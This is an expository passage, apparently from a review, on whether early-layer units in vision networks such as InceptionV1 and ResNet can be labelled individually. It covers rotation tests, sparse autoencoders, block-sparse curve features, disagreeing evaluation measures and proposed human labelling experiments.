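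Unit 1's activation reaches 1 for edges but never exceeds 0.7 for gradients, so the fifteen patches that activate it most will all show edges, and an annotator will label it "edge". The annotator will label unit 2 "colour contrast". Other people would probably agree with both labels. But nobody has written "gradient", and anyone relying on the label "edge" would wrongly expect a strong gradient to leave unit 1 inactive.

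An annotator who also saw moderate activations would find gradients among the fainter edges, and might correctly conclude that unit 1 is polysemantic. The gradient activates both units equally, whereas a faint edge activates only unit 1. A later layer could therefore distinguish the gradient from a faint edge by comparing the units, which an annotator can't do from unit 1's images alone.

Even knowing the gradient's direction is not quite enough to measure how much gradient a patch contains. The obvious method is to add 0.7 times unit 1's activation to 0.7 times unit 2's. A full-strength gradient then gives 0.98, but a full-strength edge or colour contrast gives 0.7 with no gradient present. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another, so a measurement along one of them also picks up the others.

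### Are single units special?

If features can point in any direction, labeling a single unit might work no better than labeling a random mixture of units. Some earlier researchers had concluded this about the higher layers of classifiers. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which produced 256 new units, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. It matched 80% fewer distinct concepts to the new units than to the originals. The number of concepts fell gradually as the rotation increased.

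The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues checked this by retraining the upper layers of another scene-trained AlexNet. Its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated units were about as useful for classification as the originals, but Network Dissection could label far fewer of them.

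This is good evidence for labelling single units in conv5, but much weaker evidence about early layers. Repeating the test on conv1 with the same program would show little, because Broden has no labels for edges and few conv1 units pass the threshold even before rotation. A fairer test would use the weights. Before the rectifier, any mixture of first-layer filters is itself a filter, so a researcher could fit Gabor functions to the original and rotated filters and compare the fits. The rotated filters would probably look scrambled, because each would blend stripes and colours from the whole layer.

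Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a space with 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular feature is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, so a random direction is rarely close to a feature. The test shows that units are better than random mixtures, but not whether carefully chosen mixtures are better than units.

Zhou and colleagues found that an AlexNet with batch normalisation had markedly fewer units that matched a concept than one without it, though it classified scenes slightly better. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's features away from its units. AlexNet and InceptionV1 both predate the technique, so studies of them may overstate how informative single units are in newer networks.

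### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look for well-chosen mixtures. An SAE rewrites the activations x at one position of an image as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of feature i. There are usually several times as many directions as units. If the directions have length 1, training looks for the values that minimise

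‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and the constant λ sets how much that matters.

In the two-unit example, an SAE could exactly reconstruct the activations (0.7, 0.7) as either one full-strength gradient or an edge and a colour contrast of strength 0.7 each. The total strength is 1 for the gradient and 1.4 for the pair, so the penalty correctly favours the gradient.

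The penalty can also lead to the wrong reconstruction. Suppose a patch does contain both an edge and a colour contrast, at full strength, so that the activations are (1, 1). The correct reconstruction has a total strength of 2, but a single gradient of strength 1.43 reconstructs the same activations with a smaller penalty. An SAE therefore works best when features seldom occur together. Edges and colour contrasts often do, because brightness and colour usually both change at the boundary of an object.

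### Early layers of InceptionV1

Gorton trained an SAE on each of the five layers covered by the InceptionV1 catalogue, using activations from ten positions in every ImageNet image. The SAE for conv2d0 had twice as many features as the layer has units, those for conv2d1 and conv2d2 had four times as many, and those for the two mixed layers had eight times as many.

Gorton interpreted each feature by looking at its visualisation and at photographs from ten equal bands of activation, from zero to the feature's maximum. This avoids the problem with unit 1 in the example, where the strongest patches hid the gradient.

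The real unit most like that one is number 44 in conv2d1, which Olah's team could not categorise. The SAE split it into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Feature 196, one of the gradients, seemed to respond to the same thing in every band of activation. Most of these features already had ordinary names or names from the catalogue. People apparently could not describe unit 44 because it mixed several features, and a larger vocabulary would not have helped much.

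Unit 376 in mixed3b is a less clear case. It responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same angle. The description "boundary, preferably with fur" would have fit the unit quite well without any decomposition. An SAE with enough spare directions might split many features that have a common special case, whether or not the network treats the two cases separately.

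The best evidence that people miss distributed features comes from curve features that fill gaps between the known curve units. Using drawn curves, Gorton confirmed that some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features closely match the ten known units, while others respond at angles that those units don't cover. Labelling the ten units more carefully would not have revealed these additional features.

When the SAE split "double curve" unit 359 into single-curve features, a double-curve feature remained. Gorton suspected it was an error and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the view that the unit combines two separate features. It also shows that the features an annotator sees depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

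Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents its results as examples. She thinks they reflect a general trend but doesn't try to show this systematically. The paper doesn't report what share of the features have a clear description, so there is no figure to compare with those from the catalogue, such as the 85% of first-layer units that fit two families. Gorton also judged the features herself, knowing that they came from an SAE.

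For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton at first trained SAEs on only one branch of each layer, to save computing power. Many features are spread across several branches, so these SAEs must have missed some. The examples remain valid, but they are not a full list of what these layers represent.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders trained on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, which are just above the early layers. It gives examples rather than a full survey.

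### Directions in an early ResNet layer

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared units with directions on a larger scale. They studied 256 units about ten layers from the input in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

They averaged each unit's activation over the whole image, then used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the images into groups with similar activations. The centre of each group gave one direction. To score a direction, they took the five images with the highest values along it and used a program to estimate how similar people would find those images to one another.

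The K-means directions scored higher on average than both single units and SAE directions. Their mean was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. The scale is arbitrary, so the scores rank the methods but don't show whether the difference would matter to an annotator.

The method may partly guarantee this result, because K-means groups images that activate the layer in similar ways, and such images often look alike. Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions were already better than single units in an untrained network with random weights, so the advantage can't be due entirely to learned features. In the untrained network, the images that activated a unit or direction mainly had similar colours, while in the trained network they more often belonged to the same category.

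Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity program against answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected from people about single units, so people never judged the directions. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with people reached 0.71 in the earlier layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, which is useful but well short of what would be needed to replace human judges.

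Their experiment with pairs of units is more informative about which units need decomposing. They added the activations of every possible pair and scored the sum in the same way. Most sums scored lower than the better of the two units, but a good fraction scored higher. Pairing improved scores least for the units that scored highest alone. If the scores are roughly right, some early units are best labelled alone, while others are easier to describe as part of a combination.

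Klindt and colleagues also suggest that some single units are easy to describe because the rectifier acts on each unit separately. Whenever it sets all but one unit to zero, the remaining unit has to represent the feature alone. Units that are often active while the others are not should therefore have clearer features. Consistent with this, units in their data that tended to be active with the rest of the layer had lower scores.

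### One curve feature or many?

Gorton filled gaps between curve units by adding more curve features, each covering its own range of angles. But a curve can have any orientation, so a larger SAE could presumably divide the angles into narrower ranges, and there may be no correct number of curve features.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve units and the SAE's curve features are all fragments of one continuous feature. Cammarata, who led the original study of the curve units, is one of the paper's many contributors.

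Their method replaces single directions with blocks of directions:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each D is now a small set of directions, and each z is a list of coordinates, one per direction. The method keeps only the few blocks with the largest ‖z‖ and sets the rest to zero. An ordinary SAE counts every direction it uses toward its sparsity, so it tends to cover a continuous feature with many separate pieces. A block method counts the whole block once, and the coordinates inside it can take any values.

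Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions and tested the blocks on drawn curves. One block stayed active at every orientation, while each curve unit and each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature responded only to a narrow range of orientations. When the researchers rotated a curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop.

They then split this loop into harmonics, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first harmonic repeats once, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees and the third every 120 degrees. These three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Fel and colleagues connect the second harmonic with the Olah team's observation that some curve units in earlier layers also respond to curves facing the opposite way.

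Any loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the higher ones might come from noise. To test this, Fel and colleagues gave the same block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic and a matching amount of noise. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, so noise does not explain the higher harmonics in the real data.

That test does not rule out a simpler explanation, in which the network has separate curve units and nothing more. Suppose that every unit has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of s, in radians, and that the curves peak at different angles. The variance in harmonic k of their combined response is then proportional to

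exp(−k²s²).

The table compares this with the results Fel and colleagues report. The 20-degree width in the last column was chosen to match the first row of the original response, and the other rows follow from it.

| Harmonic | Original curve response | Recovered by the block | First harmonic plus noise | Separate units, 20° wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 30% |
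| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 7% |

Separate units would produce nearly the same harmonics as the network does, so the higher harmonics may show only that the units are narrowly tuned, which the tuning curves already showed.

The better argument for a single feature is that one block covers every orientation. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because ten curve units span at most ten dimensions and the block had 16, so all ten could fit. Still, the training procedure did not have to put all the curves in one block. It probably did so because curve units with neighbouring angles are often active together, which is a property of the network.

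Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data made by adding up loops, spheres and other known shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. This shows that a block method can find continuous features where they exist. They also found that blocks describe real activations more compactly than single directions do, but they measured this on DINOv3, a modern vision transformer, not InceptionV1. They present their overall account of overlapping continuous features as a hypothesis.

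### A name plus a coordinate

If a feature is continuous, a label alone can't describe it. An annotator needs a name for the block and a coordinate for each image. If the block contained only the first harmonic, a curve of strength r at angle θ would have the coordinates

z = (r cos θ, r sin θ).

The values (0.5, 0.87) would mean a curve of strength 1 at 60 degrees, (1, 1.73) a curve of strength 2 at the same angle, and (−0.5, 0.87) a curve of strength 1 at 120 degrees.

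The catalogue already described each curve unit by a family name and a fixed angle. Here the angle is a reading that varies from image to image, so the single name "curve" can replace ten labels and also cover the angles between them.

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them gives an equally good reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore choose new axes in order of how much the block's contributions vary along them, and display the first three as red, green and blue. Patches with similar colours have similar positions on the feature, but a viewer cannot tell from the colour that a curve is at 60 degrees. Finding the angle requires showing the network drawn curves at known angles and recording where each one falls. This is easy for curves and much harder for a block whose images vary in a way that nobody can name.

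Labelling one axis of a block can be misleading. An axis from the third harmonic responds equally to curves at three angles 120 degrees apart. Someone who saw only the images for that axis would probably call it polysemantic, although the block as a whole has a simple description.

Annotators could find the coordinate easier to give than the name, because they could turn a drawn curve until it matched a patch instead of describing the angle in words. Researchers could then report disagreement in degrees. Two people who set the curve at 58 and 63 degrees nearly agree, but it is unclear how much two people disagree if one writes "upward curve" and the other "arch on the left". Fel and colleagues did not ask people to match curves this way, and curves are the only early feature they examined.

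### Measures that disagree

Most of this evidence consists of examples, so a reliable way to score every learned feature would help. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared seven measures that researchers use to evaluate SAEs. They trained three kinds of SAE on three networks and three sets of images, which gave 27 combinations.

Most of the measures correlated only weakly with each other. Only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what the theory behind SAEs predicts. Every SAE reconstructed its network's activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance, but good reconstruction was a poor predictor of results on the other measures.

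One of the seven comes close to a prediction test. A program captions small squares of each image, and a language model proposes a label from the captions of five strongly activating images. The language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activation across ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Among the 27 combinations, the highest average score was 0.43.

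Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with human performance, but only on two features, which people described as "branches" and "water". The 16 participants' average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to strong.

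All three networks were transformers, so the exact figures don't apply to the early layers of a convolutional classifier. The warning probably still applies, because both Gorton and Klindt and colleagues also used their own measures, and a different measure might have ranked the same features differently. The caption-based score would be a particularly poor choice for early features, because a language model can't recover an angle or a phase from captions that contain only "lines" and "blue".

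*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches SAE features to concepts that people have already marked in images, instead of using captions. It checks the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. SAEs of moderate size did best, so adding more directions does not always make the features clearer.

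Image pairs like these would suit early features well, for example two edges that differ only in which side is dark. Researchers lack a collection of photographs in which people have marked such properties, since existing collections mostly mark objects, their parts and attributes.

### Has anyone asked people?

None of these studies had people label decomposed early features without knowing where the images came from. Gorton interpreted her own features. The human judgments Klindt and colleagues used were all about single units, and Fel and colleagues report no human labelling of the curve block. Participants in Chiaburu and colleagues' study described only two learned features, neither from an early convolutional layer.

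The nearest human evidence concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) reviews a 2015 experiment in which participants saw several words with high values at the same position in the list, plus one that didn't belong, and had to pick out the intruder. They were right 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with a sparse version. Agreement between participants rose from 70% to 77%.

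Researchers could run the same test on early features with magnified patches in place of words. It would show whether a feature's patches have something visible in common, even if participants couldn't name it. To test labels, one group of annotators could describe each set of patches, and another group could use the descriptions to predict activations on new patches from the whole range of activations.

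The patches should come from single units, SAE features and random mixtures of units, in shuffled order. The random mixtures would show how often people find a plausible label for patches that share very little. Adding features from an SAE trained on an untrained network would help separate what the classifier learned from patterns common in photographs.

In InceptionV1's first layer, most units already fit one of two simple families, so a decomposition has little room to improve on them. It would probably help most in mixed3b, where Olah's team found many units they could not describe simply.
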